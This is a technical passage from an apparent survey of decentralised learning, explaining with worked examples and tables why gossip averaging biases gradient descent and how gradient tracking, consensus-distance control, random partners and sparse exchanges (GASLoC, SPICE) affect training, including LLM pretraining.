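| Round | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Gradient of learner 1 | Gradient of learner 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | −6 | 6 |
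| 2 | 6.6 | 5.4 | −5.4 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 6.54 | 5.46 | −5.46 | 5.46 |
| Limit | 6.545 | 5.455 | −5.455 | 5.455 |

After one round both learners hold 6, the best possible value, but they move away from it in the next round. The two gradients at 6 add up to zero, but neither is zero by itself, so each learner steps towards its own optimum. The values stop changing at 6.545 and 5.455, where these steps exactly undo the effect of averaging.

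Yuan and colleagues give another way to see this. If W is symmetric, the learners are in effect doing ordinary gradient descent on a different function,

α Σ_i f_i(x_i) + ½ Σ w_ij (x_i − x_j)²,

where the second sum runs over the links. It charges the learners for disagreeing, but only at a finite price. For the two learners, agreeing on 6 costs 3.6, while stopping at 6.545 and 5.455 costs 3.27.

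The mean in this example is exactly 6 only because the two losses are equally curved. If learner 1's loss is (x − 12)², which is twice as curved, the average loss is lowest at 8. The learners then stop at 8.47 and 7.06, with a mean of 7.76, so even averaging the finished models would not give 8.

### The size of the error

For the two learners with equally curved losses, the error has a simple formula. Let d be the gap between their values and λ₂ the second-largest eigenvalue of W. One round turns d into λ₂d − α(d − 12), which leaves d unchanged when

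d = 12α/(1 − λ₂ + α).

Each learner ends up half this distance from 6. Weaker averaging makes the error larger, as the table shows for α = 0.1.

| Weight on own value | Weight on the other's | λ₂ | Contraction factor | Final values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 6.545 and 5.455 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 8 and 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.8 | 6.316 and 5.684 |

The last two rows have the same contraction factor but very different errors, because the gradients push the learners apart in the same direction every round. If λ₂ is 0.8, most of each push survives into the next round and the pushes accumulate. If λ₂ is −0.8, what remains of each push changes sign every round and mostly cancels the next one. Chen and colleagues therefore warn against confusing λ₂ with the contraction factor, which is the larger of |λ₂| and |λ_n|, where λ_n is the smallest eigenvalue.

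They also give a general bound. It assumes that W is symmetric and doubly stochastic and that the curvature of every loss lies between two positive numbers, μ and L. With a small enough fixed step, the average squared distance from the best model falls exponentially to at most

8α²κ²b/(1 − λ₂)².

Here κ is L/μ, and b is the average squared length of the learners' gradients at the best common model, which measures how much their data differ. For the two learners with weights of 1/2, b is 36 and the bound is 2.88, while the actual squared distance is 0.30. The constant is loose, but the dependence on α, b and λ₂ matches the formula for small steps. If all the learners' losses have the same minimum, b is zero and the error disappears.

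Neural networks do not have such well-behaved losses, but *On Nonconvex Decentralized Gradient Descent* (2016) shows that a similar bound on the disagreement between the models still holds, proportional to the step size and inversely proportional to the spectral gap. The bound is the sum of a geometric series. If each round of gradient steps adds at most αD to the disagreement, and each round of averaging multiplies the existing disagreement by at most the contraction factor ρ, the total never exceeds αD(1 + ρ + ρ² + …) = αD/(1 − ρ).

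Early bounds were much looser for large networks because they contained a constant that grew exponentially with the number of learners. *Distributed Subgradient Methods and Quantization Effects* (Nedić, Olshevsky and colleagues, 2008) used the n²/η bound on averaging to replace it with a constant that grows polynomially. For a line of 100 learners with weights of 1/3, this reduces the constant from about 10⁴⁹ to about 10⁷.

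Extra rounds of averaging between gradient steps reduce the error without changing the method, but only up to a point. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, ten rounds per step change the final values from 8 and 4 to 6.60 and 5.40, with ten times the traffic. A smaller step size α also reduces the error but slows training. The distance of the two learners' mean from 6 shrinks a thousandfold in 66 rounds with α = 0.1, and in 688 rounds with α = 0.01.

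If the step size shrinks over time, the error goes to zero. With α = 1/t in round t, the two learners are still about 0.006 from 6 after 1,000 rounds. Chen and colleagues show that, in general, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/t² with exact gradients and to 1/t with noisy ones.

Steps that are too large make the models diverge. Yuan and colleagues prove convergence for convex losses if the step size α is at most (1 + λ_n)/L. In the last row of the table this limit is 0.2, and above it the gap between the two learners grows every round. Yuan and colleagues also tried a network of 100 learners with 30% of all possible links, for which their limit was 0.1038. The learners converged with that step size and diverged with 0.12.

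### Averaging the gradients too

The bias would vanish if every learner used the average gradient instead of its own. The average gradient is zero at the best common model, so no learner would move away from it. Average consensus could compute this average if the gradients stayed fixed, but they change as the models do.

Gradient tracking handles the changes by adding them in as they occur. Each learner keeps a second vector, y_i, which starts at its own gradient. In each round it computes

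x_i(t+1) = Σ_j w_ij x_j(t) − αy_i(t),

y_i(t+1) = Σ_j w_ij y_j(t) + ∇f_i(x_i(t+1)) − ∇f_i(x_i(t)).

The first part of the second line averages the estimates, which keeps their total constant if the columns of W sum to one. The second part adds the change in the learner's own gradient. The mean of the y_i therefore always equals the mean of the current gradients, and every y_i approaches that mean as the models stop changing.

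From the same start as before, with weights of 1/2 and α = 0.1, the two learners now behave like this:

| Round | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | y_1 | y_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | −6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6.6 | 5.4 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 5.94 | 6.06 | −0.66 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 6.066 | 5.934 | 0.126 | −0.126 |
| 5 | 5.987 | 6.013 | −0.079 | 0.079 |
| Limit | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

They still move away from 6 in the second round, because the first gradients to reach y have not yet been averaged. But by round 7 they are within about 0.002 of 6.

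Nedić, Olshevsky and Shi (2016), in *Achieving Geometric Convergence for Distributed Optimization over Time-Varying Graphs*, prove that the method, which they call DIGing, works when the links change from round to round. If the losses are convex and at least one is strongly convex (its curvature stays above some positive number), the error shrinks exponentially under a fixed step size. To choose a safe step size, the learners need upper limits on how many learners there are and how many rounds the links take to connect them all, but not the eigenvalues of W. A second version uses push-sum to handle one-way links.

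Each message now carries two vectors instead of one. On the line of four, a billion-parameter model then takes 48 gigabytes of traffic per round instead of 24. Each learner also has to store y_i and its previous gradient, each as large as the model. *EXTRA* (2014) also removes the bias with a fixed step, but it does so by subtracting successive updates so that their constant errors cancel.

Gradient tracking removes only the error caused by differences between the learners, so any noise in the gradients remains. Chen and colleagues describe methods that also reuse stored gradients to cancel the noise, and these methods reach the exact optimum for strongly convex losses.

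### Decentralised SGD against a server

Training on large datasets uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small random batch of data. Until 2017, researchers mostly treated decentralised SGD as a fallback for networks that could not support a server. Lian, Zhang and colleagues asked in *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?* (2017) whether it could be better even where a server is available.

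D-PSGD is decentralised gradient descent with random batches. A learner can compute its gradient while it exchanges models with its neighbours, because neither task needs the result of the other. If the exchange takes less time than the computation, communication adds no delay. On a ring, each learner exchanges models with only two others, however large the network, while a server has to exchange models with all n learners.

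Lian and colleagues prove that with n learners, once the number of rounds K is large enough, the average squared gradient at the mean model falls in proportion to 1/√(nK), the same rate as with a server. Doubling the number of learners therefore halves the number of rounds needed to reach the same accuracy. The proof does not require convex losses.

The number of rounds required can be very large, though. For a ring, the theorem guarantees this speedup only if n grows no faster than K^(1/9) when all learners draw on the same data, or K^(1/13) when each has its own part. Doubling the size of the ring would then require 512 times as many rounds in the first case and 8,192 times as many in the second. Lian and colleagues suggest that these limits could be improved, and their experiments needed far fewer rounds.

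The D-PSGD experiments used up to 112 GPUs, each acting as one learner, to train image classifiers on CIFAR-10. When the network was artificially slowed, D-PSGD completed a pass through the data up to ten times faster than the two centralised methods, a parameter server and all-reduce. Low bandwidth slowed the parameter server most, while high latency slowed all-reduce most because all-reduce needs more successive messages. On a fast network, all three methods took about the same time.

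A second set of experiments used up to 16 machines with one GPU each, connected by inexpensive gigabit Ethernet. The machines formed a ring, and in the 16-machine run, each also had a link to the machine furthest from it on the ring.

| Machines | Epochs to reach a training loss of 0.2 | Final test error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 80 | |
| 4 | 20 | 7.15% |
| 8 | 10 | 7.46% |
| 16 | 5 | 7.35% |

An epoch took only 3% longer than on a single machine. The faster training did not reduce accuracy compared with the original publication of this network architecture, which reported a test error of 7.51%. Each machine used 22 to 33 megabytes per second of the 100 to 120 that the connection could carry.

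These results are good evidence for using decentralised training on slow networks. They are weaker evidence about learners whose data differ, because the image experiments did not deliberately give the machines different data. The largest run also used extra links, so it does not show how a plain ring of 16 would perform.

### Local steps and changing graphs

By 2020, researchers had separate theories for federated averaging, random gossip, fixed graphs and several other arrangements. *A Unified Theory of Decentralized SGD with Changing Topology and Local Updates* (Koloskova, Loizou and colleagues, 2020) covers them all with one analysis. Each learner takes a gradient step and then averages, using a symmetric, doubly stochastic matrix that can change from round to round. The matrix can also be the identity in some rounds, called local steps, so that the learners train without communicating.

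The order of averaging and the gradient step can matter. If the two learners with weights of 1/2 average after the gradient step instead of before it, they both reach 6 exactly, because one round of averaging gives them the same model. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, they still end with different models, at 7.71 and 4.29.

Koloskova and colleagues assume only that each block of τ rounds reduces the expected squared distance from the mean by at least a fraction p, so a single round need not reduce disagreement. On the line of four, for example, learners that average in alternating pairs may make no progress in one round, but they remove at least half the squared distance every two rounds, so τ = 2 and p = 1/2. Federated averaging with all learners taking part has p = 1, and τ is the number of steps between visits to the server.

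For strongly convex losses, the error after T steps is at most of order

σ²/(nμT) + L(τ²b + τpσ²)/(μ²p²T²) + (LτR²/p) e^(−μpT/(τL)),

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here σ² is the variance of the gradient noise, R is the initial distance from the best model, and the other letters are as before.

- The first term comes from noise. It shrinks as learners are added and does not depend on the graph, the local steps or the differences in data.
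- The second term contains b, the measure of how much the data differ. Sparse graphs and long gaps between exchanges increase it, but it falls faster, as 1/T².
- The third term is what remains of the starting error, and it vanishes exponentially.

If the gradients are noisy, the first term eventually dominates, and using a sparse graph then makes almost no difference. The number of steps this takes depends on the graph, and is on the order of τn/p for the part of the second term that comes from noise. Ignoring the other constants, that is about 38,000 steps for a ring of 100 learners with weights of 1/3, and at most about 500 for a Ramanujan expander with four neighbours per learner.

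The network enters the bound only through the ratio p/τ. Averaging half as often therefore has the same effect on the bound as using a graph that mixes half as well. Local steps save traffic, but they let the models drift towards their own optima. Take two learners with the losses (x − 12)² and x²/2, whose average loss is lowest at 8, and let them average exactly after every τ steps with α = 0.1:

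| Steps between averages | Value after averaging |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 7.85 |
| 5 | 7.46 |
| 10 | 6.94 |
| Very many | 6 |

With very many steps, each learner reaches its own optimum and the average is 6, halfway between 12 and 0. The learner with the steeper loss should influence the result more, but it loses this advantage because it reaches its optimum early and then stops moving. With ten steps and α = 0.01, the result is 7.88.

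Koloskova and colleagues also prove that this method's dependence on differences in data is unavoidable. For any fixed table other than J, there are simple losses without noise for which the number of steps needed to reach a target error ε grows at least like √(b/ε)(1 − p)/p. Reducing the error a hundredfold then takes about ten times as many steps, whereas with exponential convergence it would take only a fixed number of extra steps.

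This limit does not apply to methods with a different update, such as gradient tracking. For example, *Decentralized Federated Learning by Partial Message Exchange* (Sha, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for differences between neighbours and proves exponential convergence on two-way links, even though each message contains only a random selection of parameters.

To test the theory, Koloskova and colleagues ran 25 learners with simple quadratic losses on a ring, a torus and a complete graph, adjusting the step size for each case. With high noise, neither the graph nor the differences between the losses affected the number of steps. Without noise, raising b tenfold multiplied the number of steps by about √10, as the formula predicts. These tests confirm the formula only for the kind of loss it assumes, and later experiments with neural networks raise doubts about how much the spectral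 gap matters in practice.

The theory also allowed for faster methods. Gorbunov and colleagues report that for smooth, strongly convex losses, the best possible number of communication rounds grows like √(κχ), where χ is again λ_max/λ_min for the Laplacian. The number of exact gradient computations per learner need only grow like √κ, whatever the graph. On a sparse graph, reaching both limits requires several rounds of averaging per gradient step. They describe it as an open question whether the whole framework of Koloskova and colleagues can be sped up in this way.

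### One-way links and part-time learners

The 2020 framework needs symmetric weights, so it excludes one-way links. *Sporadic Gradient Tracking over Directed Graphs* (Zehtabi, Han and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to general directed graphs, including those for which no doubly stochastic table exists. Its method also lets each learner skip computing or communicating in some rounds, which suits networks whose devices have unequal processors and connections.

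The Spod-GT method uses two tables of weights, an idea from earlier gradient-tracking methods such as Push-Pull. The learners average their models with row-stochastic weights to bring the models into agreement, and each receiver can choose these weights for itself. They share out their gradient estimates with column-stochastic weights to preserve the total, and each sender chooses these. Neither table has to be doubly stochastic, and the learners do not need the division that push-sum uses.

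This works even though the learners may weight each other's models unequally. If the models have settled on a common value, the gradient estimates must all be zero, since otherwise the models would still be changing. Because the estimates add up to the sum of the learners' gradients, that sum is also zero. When the losses are convex, this means the common value minimizes the average loss.

Skipping rounds weakens this argument. In Spod-GT, a learner that does not compute a gradient contributes zero to the total for that round. If learner 1 in the original two-learner example computes in every round and learner 2 in only half of them, the total is on average (x − 12) + x/2, which is zero at 8 instead of 6. Zehtabi and colleagues prove convergence for non-convex losses as long as each learner computes often enough, and the minimum frequency depends on how much the learners' gradients differ.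 They also derive a minimum frequency for communication, which depends on the graph. In their image-classification experiments, Spod-GT reached a given accuracy sooner than gradient-tracking methods that require the same work from every learner.

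## 2021 to 2026: how close to the mean the models need to be

In the 2020 bound by Koloskova and colleagues, the speed of training depends on p, the fraction by which averaging reduces the squared distance from the mean. Exact averaging has p = 1, while one round on a ring of 32 learners with weights of 1/3 has p ≈ 0.025. Running 27 rounds after every gradient step would raise the ring's p to about 0.5 but require 27 times the traffic. Whether the extra traffic is worthwhile depends on how much disagreement between the models harms training in practice, which a worst-case bound may exaggerate.

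### A critical distance

Kong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Consensus Control for Decentralized Deep Learning*, first measured the harm from inexact averaging. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with learners that all drew on the same data. With 16 learners connected in a ring, the classifier was 0.5 percentage points less accurate than with exact averaging (92.4% against 92.9%). With 64 learners, the gap was 3.1 points.

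They then asked how far apart the models can be before training slows down. Their measure is the consensus distance Ξ, the root mean square distance of the models from their mean x̄:

Ξ² = (1/n) Σ_i ‖x_i − x̄‖².

They prove that decentralised SGD converges at the same rate as SGD with exact averaging if, in every round,

Ξ² ≤ ασ²/(Ln) + ‖∇f(x̄)‖²/(8L²).

As before, α is the step size, σ² is the variance of the gradient noise and L is the largest curvature of the losses. The right-hand side is the square of the critical consensus distance. It does not depend on the graph, and it is above zero unless both the noise and the gradient are zero, so the models don't have to agree exactly.

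The second term accounts for each learner computing its gradient at its own model instead of at the mean, which changes the gradient by at most L times the distance between the two. If Ξ² is at most ‖∇f(x̄)‖²/(8L²), the error in the average gradient is at most 1/√8, or about 35%, of the gradient's length, so the mean model still moves downhill. The first term allows some extra disagreement because noise already disturbs the gradient.

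Nobody knows L and σ² for a neural network, so the critical distance has to come from experiments. Measuring Ξ would require the exact mean, so Kong and colleagues have each learner record how far one round of averaging moves its model. If Θ is the root mean square of these moves, Ξ is at most 2Θ/p. On the line of four with values (12, 0, 0, 0) and weights of 1/3, the moves are −4, 4, 0 and 0, so Θ is 2.8. The bound is then 16, compared with a true distance of 5.2.

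### The start of training matters most

Kong and colleagues trained for 300 passes through the data and cut the step size tenfold after passes 150 and 225, which divided training into three phases. In each run, the learners used a ring in one phase and exact averaging in the other two. During the ring phase, they either averaged once per step or repeated the averaging until Ξ was below a half or a quarter of its usual maximum. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly.

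| Learners | Phase on the ring | One round per step | Half the distance | A quarter | Exact throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | First | 91.78 | 92.36 | 92.74 | 92.82 |
| 32 | Second | 93.04 | 92.99 | 92.87 | 92.82 |
| 32 | Third | 92.60 | 92.82 | 92.85 | 92.82 |
| 64 | First | 90.31 | 92.18 | 92.45 | 92.71 |
| 64 | Second | 93.14 | 92.94 | 92.79 | 92.71 |
| 64 | Third | 92.23 | 92.50 | 92.60 | 92.71 |

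Most of the damage occurs in the first phase, and neither exact averaging for the rest of training nor longer training repairs it. With 32 learners, extending the first phase from 150 to 250 passes raised accuracy from 91.78% to 92.04%, a smaller gain than came from halving the models' distance from their mean. Reducing that distance below a quarter of its usual value made no clear difference.

The smaller step size α probably explains why distance from the mean matters less in later phases. According to Kong and colleagues, Ξ² is typically proportional to α², while the noise term in the critical distance is proportional to α. A tenfold cut in the step size therefore reduces Ξ² a hundredfold but the noise term only tenfold.

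In the second phase, looser averaging slightly improved accuracy. Kong and colleagues suggest that disagreement between the models acts as useful noise. But the evidence for this benefit is thin. The improvement disappeared when they trained without momentum, and on ImageNet-32, a larger set of small images, the best accuracy for 32 learners with looser averaging in the corresponding phase was 51.79%, compared with 51.98% for exact averaging.

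In practice, extra communication is best done early in training. With 32 learners, keeping the models' distance from their mean at a quarter of its usual maximum in the first phase and averaging once per step afterwards gave 92.81% accuracy, the same as exact averaging. However, repeated averaging lengthened an ImageNet-32 run on 16 GPUs from about 7 hours to 12.

### Larger steps and the effective number of neighbours

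Noisy gradients force a learner to take small steps, and averaging allows larger ones by cancelling some of the noise. In *Beyond spectral gap*, Vogels, Hendrikx and Jaggi (2022) argue that these larger steps are the main benefit of averaging when all learners draw on the same data, and that the usual theory does not account for it. The theory requires smaller steps as the spectral gap shrinks. On an infinite ring the gap is zero, so the permitted step size is also zero. Yet in their experiments, larger rings trained faster until the benefit levelled off.

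They illustrate the point with a problem that they can solve exactly. All learners minimise ½‖x‖², but each sees only the noisy gradient d(dᵀx), where d is a fresh vector of random numbers in every step. If x has 100 entries, a single learner with step size α multiplies its expected squared error by

(1 − α)² + 101α²

per step. The first term is the progress and the second the noise. Exact averaging over n learners divides the second term by n. For 32 learners, the best step sizes give these results:

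| Setting | Best step size | Error removed per step | Steps for a thousandfold reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One learner alone | 0.0098 | 1.0% | 702 |
| Ring with weights of 1/3 | about 0.056 | 7.9% | about 85 |
| Exact averaging | 0.24 | 24% | 26 |

If the learners averaged exactly but kept the step size of 0.0098, they would still need 357 steps. Most of the speedup therefore comes from the larger step size.

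Vogels and colleagues obtain the figures for the ring by replacing n with an effective number of neighbours, which they define by comparing two groups of learners. In the first group, each learner multiplies its value by √γ in every step, where γ is between 0 and 1, and adds random noise with variance 1. The second group does the same but then averages with W in every step. The effective number is the first group's long-run total variance divided by the second's.

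The formula follows from the eigenvalues of W. In the second group, a pattern with eigenvalue λ has a variance v that settles where v = λ²(γv + 1), so v = λ²/(1 − γλ²). Without averaging, every pattern has variance 1/(1 − γ). For a symmetric W, the effective number is therefore

n_W(γ) = [1/(1 − γ)] / [(1/n) Σ_i λ_i²/(1 − γλ_i²)].

On the line of four with weights of 1/3, the effective number is 2.25 for γ = 0, 3.4 for γ = 0.9 and 3.9 for γ = 0.99. When γ is small, noise dies out before it spreads far, so a learner benefits only from its direct neighbours. Small steps put γ close to 1, and noise then lasts long enough for the whole network to average it.

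For 32 learners with Metropolis weights, the formula ranks graphs differently from the spectral gap:

| Graph | Spectral gap | n_W for γ = 0 | γ = 0.951 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.031 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| Ring | 0.013 | 3 | 8.9 | 17.1 |
| 4 × 8 torus | 0.117 | 5 | 20.6 | 28.5 |
| Complete | 1 | 32 | 32 | 32 |

The star has more than twice the ring's gap but far fewer effective neighbours, because each outer learner gives 31/32 of the weight to its own value and so keeps nearly all its own noise. The formula also explains why enlarging a ring eventually stops helping. For γ = 0.951, a ring of 8 learners has 6.7 effective neighbours, a ring of 16 has 8.6, and larger rings have about 8.9.

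Vogels and colleagues tested these ideas with 32 learners on CIFAR-10, trying many step sizes for each graph and comparing the training loss after 2,500 steps. The star did worse than the ring and could not use step sizes as large. Across all the graphs, the effective number for γ = 0.951 tracked the results much better than the spectral gap did.

They chose that value of γ to fit the results, so a good match is weaker evidence than a correct prediction made in advance. A separate test supports the idea more directly. They repeated 100 steps of training many times from one saved state and measured how strongly the models of different learners varied together. The simple noise process closely reproduced the pattern. A second experiment, with 64 learners, another dataset and no momentum, gave similar results. Their proofs cover only convex losses.

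### One exact average at the end

*On the Surprising Effectiveness of a Single Global Merging in Decentralized Learning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looked mainly at learners whose data differ, which neither of the previous two studies did. It used 32 learners and a random split of the images that left each learner with many examples of a few classes and almost none of the others. In each round, a learner contacted one random partner with probability 0.2, or about 60 exchanges per learner over 300 rounds.

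Before the last step, the individual models did poorly on test images from all classes, hardly better than models trained with no communication. Zhu and colleagues then computed the exact average of all 32 models once, and the merged model's accuracy was close to that of federated averaging. Averaging models that had never communicated failed badly. In a related experiment with 16 learners, averaging such models gave an accuracy near zero.

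Occasional exchanges can therefore make the mean model better than tests of the individual models suggest. For a convex loss, the loss of the mean model cannot exceed the mean of the models' losses. Neural networks have no such guarantee, since two good models can have a region of high loss between them. Zhu and colleagues call models mergeable if the loss of their weighted average is no higher than the weighted average of their losses. When they plotted the loss around 16 sparsely communicating models, the models lay in a ring of high loss around a basin of low loss, and their mean fell inside the basin. At every stage of training they checked, the mean did better than the individual models.

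By their formula for communication, a learner sends the equivalent of about 62 models over 300 rounds, including the final average. Running ring all-reduce in every round would bring that to about 600. Learners that cannot run all-reduce can approximate the final average with several rounds of gossip.

Zhu and colleagues also varied when the learners averaged exactly. They trained 16 learners on CIFAR-100, using exact averaging in only a tenth or a twentieth of the rounds and sparse exchanges in the rest. Final accuracy was highest when the exact rounds came late, whereas Kong and colleagues found that the early rounds mattered most.

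The difference in data can account for much of this. When all learners draw on the same data, their gradients shrink together as they approach a good model. Learners with different data keep moving apart even near the best common model, as in the earlier two-learner example, so their disagreement stays roughly constant while the critical distance shrinks with the average gradient. The step size also matters. Zhu and colleagues assume a constant one in their theory, but Kong and colleagues cut it on a schedule, which brings the models together without extra messages.

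The theory behind the single merge is weaker than the experiments. Zhu and colleagues prove that the mean model can match the convergence rate of SGD with exact averaging, and that disagreement can speed up training, but they assume that every step that reduces the loss also moves the models towards regions of higher curvature. They also need a step size between 1/L and 2/L, identical starting models and an average gradient that stays above zero, so the theorem describes training only before it converges.

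### Language models with random partners

When learners train a language model, they usually all get text from the same source, so differences in their data matter less. Traffic is a greater concern because the models are so large. DiLoCo, a method from 2023, reduces the traffic by having learners train separately for many steps between rounds of all-reduce. After each round, an outer optimiser treats the average change in the models as a gradient and applies momentum to it. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* proposes GASLoC, which replaces the all-reduce with gossip.

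In each round of GASLoC, every learner j trains its model x_j locally to get y_j. Learner i then receives y_j from each of its partners and averages the differences x_i − y_j over itself and them. Its outer optimiser uses this average as the gradient. Without momentum and with an outer step size of one, learner i's new model is the plain average of these y_j. If every learner is partnered with every other, GASLoC is the same as DiLoCo.

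In each round, the learners agree on a new random order of the whole group, which determines their partners. In the one-partner version, the first learner exchanges models with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. In the two-partner version, the order forms a ring.

Any two learners form a pair with probability 1/(n − 1), which makes the expected Laplacian easy to calculate. When pairs average their values, one round subtracts Λx from the values x, where Λ is half the Laplacian of the pairs, and

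E[Λ] = n/(2(n − 1)) · (I − J).

Since I − J removes the mean and leaves the rest unchanged, every pattern of disagreement shrinks at the same expected rate, including the long waves that fade slowly on a fixed ring. Four learners can be paired in three ways, and on average each learner gives weight 1/2 to its own value and 1/6 to each of the others.

With one partner, the earlier argument for randomised gossip applies, so a round multiplies the squared distance by 1 − n/(2(n − 1)) on average, or about half for a large group. Two partners, each with a weight of 1/4, reduce it to about three eighths. For 32 learners, this leads to the following numbers for a thousandfold reduction in root mean square distance:

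| Partners | Rounds | Models sent per learner |
|---|---|---|
| One, random | 20 | 20 |
| Two, random | 14 | 28 |
| Two, fixed ring with weights of 1/3 | 536 | 1,072 |

The random exchanges in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues benefit from the same effect. If 32 learners average in random pairs and each takes part in a round with probability 0.2, the round has p ≈ 0.10, four times the ring's value, and uses a tenth of the ring's traffic.

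Outer momentum is a second way to speed up averaging, and works like the methods that reuse the previous value. Let χ be the inverse of the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the Laplacian, with each learner's link weights scaled to sum to one. The convergence bound for a fixed graph contains χ without momentum and √χ with it. For a ring of 32 learners, χ is about 104 and √χ about 10. The version that performed best in the experiments combines momentum with random partners, but no theorem yet covers this combination because the bounds for random partners leave momentum out.

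In the main comparison, learners trained a model with 134 million parameters on 2.7 billion tokens (pieces of text) and communicated every 30 steps. The table gives the validation loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct next token. A lower loss is better.

| Method | 8 learners | 16 learners | 32 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | 3.30 | 3.40 | 3.53 |
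| GASLoC, two random partners | 3.32 | 3.45 | 3.62 |
| GASLoC, one random partner | 3.34 | 3.49 | 3.66 |
| GASLoC, fixed ring | 3.32 | 3.45 | 3.81 |

With 8 or 16 learners, averaging over the fixed ring did as well as averaging with two random partners, even though the ring's spectral gap is much smaller. With 32, the ring was clearly worse. A small gap can therefore be harmless up to some number of learners and raise the loss beyond it. Exact averaging still gave the lowest loss with 32 learners. Its loss was 0.09 lower than that of the two-partner version, which means the two-partner version gave correct tokens a probability about 9% lower on average. A model with 551 million parameters showed the same trend. With 8 learners, averaging with two random partners matched DiLoCo's loss of 2.64, but with 16 its loss was 2.72, compared with 2.67 for DiLoCo.

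Loose averaging can make up for this on uneven networks. In a simulation with eight learners, one of which had 10% of the others' bandwidth, the one-partner version of GASLoC reached a comparable loss sooner than DiLoCo. The learner with the slow connection did 15 local steps per round while the others did 30, so the others did not wait long for it. In DiLoCo, all the learners had to wait for the slow connection.

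### Sparse messages to more partners

A learner that shares its whole model must send another full message for each additional partner. SPICE, by Cagnasso and colleagues, instead sends a small selection of parameters to many partners. CHOCO-Gossip also shortens messages, but it needs fixed partners because a receiver can use a new message only if it has received the sender's earlier ones. SPICE sends the current values of the selected parameters, so any learner can use them without earlier messages.

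A learner divides its model into blocks of 4,096 parameters and sends those with the largest accumulated changes in each block, for example 128, or 3.125% of the model. It adds each new change to those it has not yet sent, so a parameter that changes slowly but steadily is eventually selected. For each parameter, the receiver averages its own value with those it has received.

If one learner sends a parameter that its partner does not send, only the partner changes its value for that parameter, which shifts the mean just as a lost message does. The evidence that training tolerates such shifts comes from experiments.

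Cagnasso and colleagues trained a 134-million-parameter model on 2.7 billion tokens, using 32 learners that communicated after every step. The table gives traffic as the number of parameter values each learner sends per step, divided by the model size. SPICE and CHOCO-SGD, the training version of CHOCO-Gossip, also have to send the positions of the selected parameters.

| Method | Partners | Values sent | Validation loss |
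|---|---|---|---|
| Exact averaging of gradients | All | 1.94 | 3.17 |
| SPICE | 16 | 0.5 | 3.20 |
| GASLoC | 2 | 2 | 3.24 |
| GASLoC | 1 | 1 | 3.28 |
| CHOCO-SGD | 31 | 0.97 | 3.47 |

SPICE came closest to exact averaging while sending about a quarter as many values. When traffic was low, learners did better with a few parameters from each of many partners than with many parameters from a few partners. With 128 learners, SPICE reached 3.23 and two-partner GASLoC reached 3.37. Each SPICE learner had 64 partners in that comparison, so both methods sent the same number of values, and SPICE's advantage came from spreading them across more partners.

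SPICE also performed well on a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, although the test used only eight learners. It reached a loss of 2.368, compared with 2.367 for two-partner GASLoC and 2.362 for exact averaging, while sending an eighth as many values as GASLoC.

Cagnasso and colleagues measured quality in runs with simulated exchanges, and timed SPICE separately on eight GPUs in one machine with artificially limited connections. At 1 gigabit per second, SPICE completed so many more steps than exact averaging in the same time that its loss was 6% lower. In another test, they slowed the links between two groups of learners to 100 megabits per second, and SPICE kept about two thirds of its normal speed, or 86% if learners stopped waiting for late messages.

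Ajanthan, Ramasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *AsyncMesh*, loosen the averaging in another way. Their learners average a random 5% of the parameters and keep training while the messages travel, so each average is out of date when it arrives. To correct for this, a learner adds its own typical change over the delay to the average. If the old average of a parameter is 5 and the learner's value usually rises by 0.3 during the delay, the learner uses 5.3. They report that models with up to one billion parameters trained this way matched those trained with full synchronisation. Their proof that sparse averaging leads to agreement requires a step size proportional to the share of parameters averaged. Their experiments use the normal step size, so the proof does not cover them.

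### When tighter averaging is worth its traffic

When all learners draw on the same data, the case for tight averaging is strongest early in training, while the steps are large. Learners can get closer to the mean by sending more messages or by taking smaller steps, but only sending more messages fits what Vogels and colleagues found, because smaller steps give up the speed that averaging was supposed to provide. On a ring of 32 with γ = 0.951, five rounds per step raise the effective number of neighbours from 8.9 to 18.6. A 4 × 8 torus reaches 20.6 with one round and less than half as many messages, so changing the links, where possible, is more efficient than repeating rounds on a poorly connected graph.

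Once the step size has fallen, the same learners can average approximately with little harm to the result. For language models, approximate averaging is also reasonable from the start if the network is slow, because the learners can take more steps in the same time, which can make up for slightly less progress per step. On a fast network with many learners, exact averaging still gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of text.

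When the learners' data differ, the location of those differences in the network also matters. Vogels, Hendrikx and Jaggi (2023), in *Beyond spectral gap (extended)*, show that with a constant step size, differences in data change where the learners settle but have little effect on how they get there. The spectral gap matters most when distant learners have the most different data.

The ring of 32 gives an extreme example. Suppose learner i has the loss (x − c_i)²/2, the weights are 1/3 and α = 0.01. If the c_i form a single wave around the ring, the learners' final values differ by 44% as much as the c_i do. If the c_i alternate between 1 and −1 from one learner to the next, the final values differ by only 0.7% as much. The graph and weights are the same in both cases and the differences between the c_i are similar in size, but in the second case every learner's neighbours have the opposite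 kind of data.

With such data, there are two reasons to average tightly near the end. If each learner will use its own model, the models have to agree by then, which either smaller steps or more messages can achieve. If only the mean will be used, one exact average may be enough, provided that the learners have communicated throughout. But a final average removes only the disagreement. If drift during training has moved the mean away from the best model, as it did for the two learners with unequally curved losses, the merged model still has that error.

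## 2019 to 2026: data sizes, starting models and untrusted members in federated learning

Most of the methods so far give every learner the same influence on the result, regardless of how much data it has. In federated averaging, the server usually weights each model by the learner's number of examples, n_i. Suppose the four learners on the line hold 300, 100, 100 and 100 examples and start with the values (12, 0, 0, 0). A server using these weights would compute (300 × 12)/600 = 6, while the equally weighted mean is 3.

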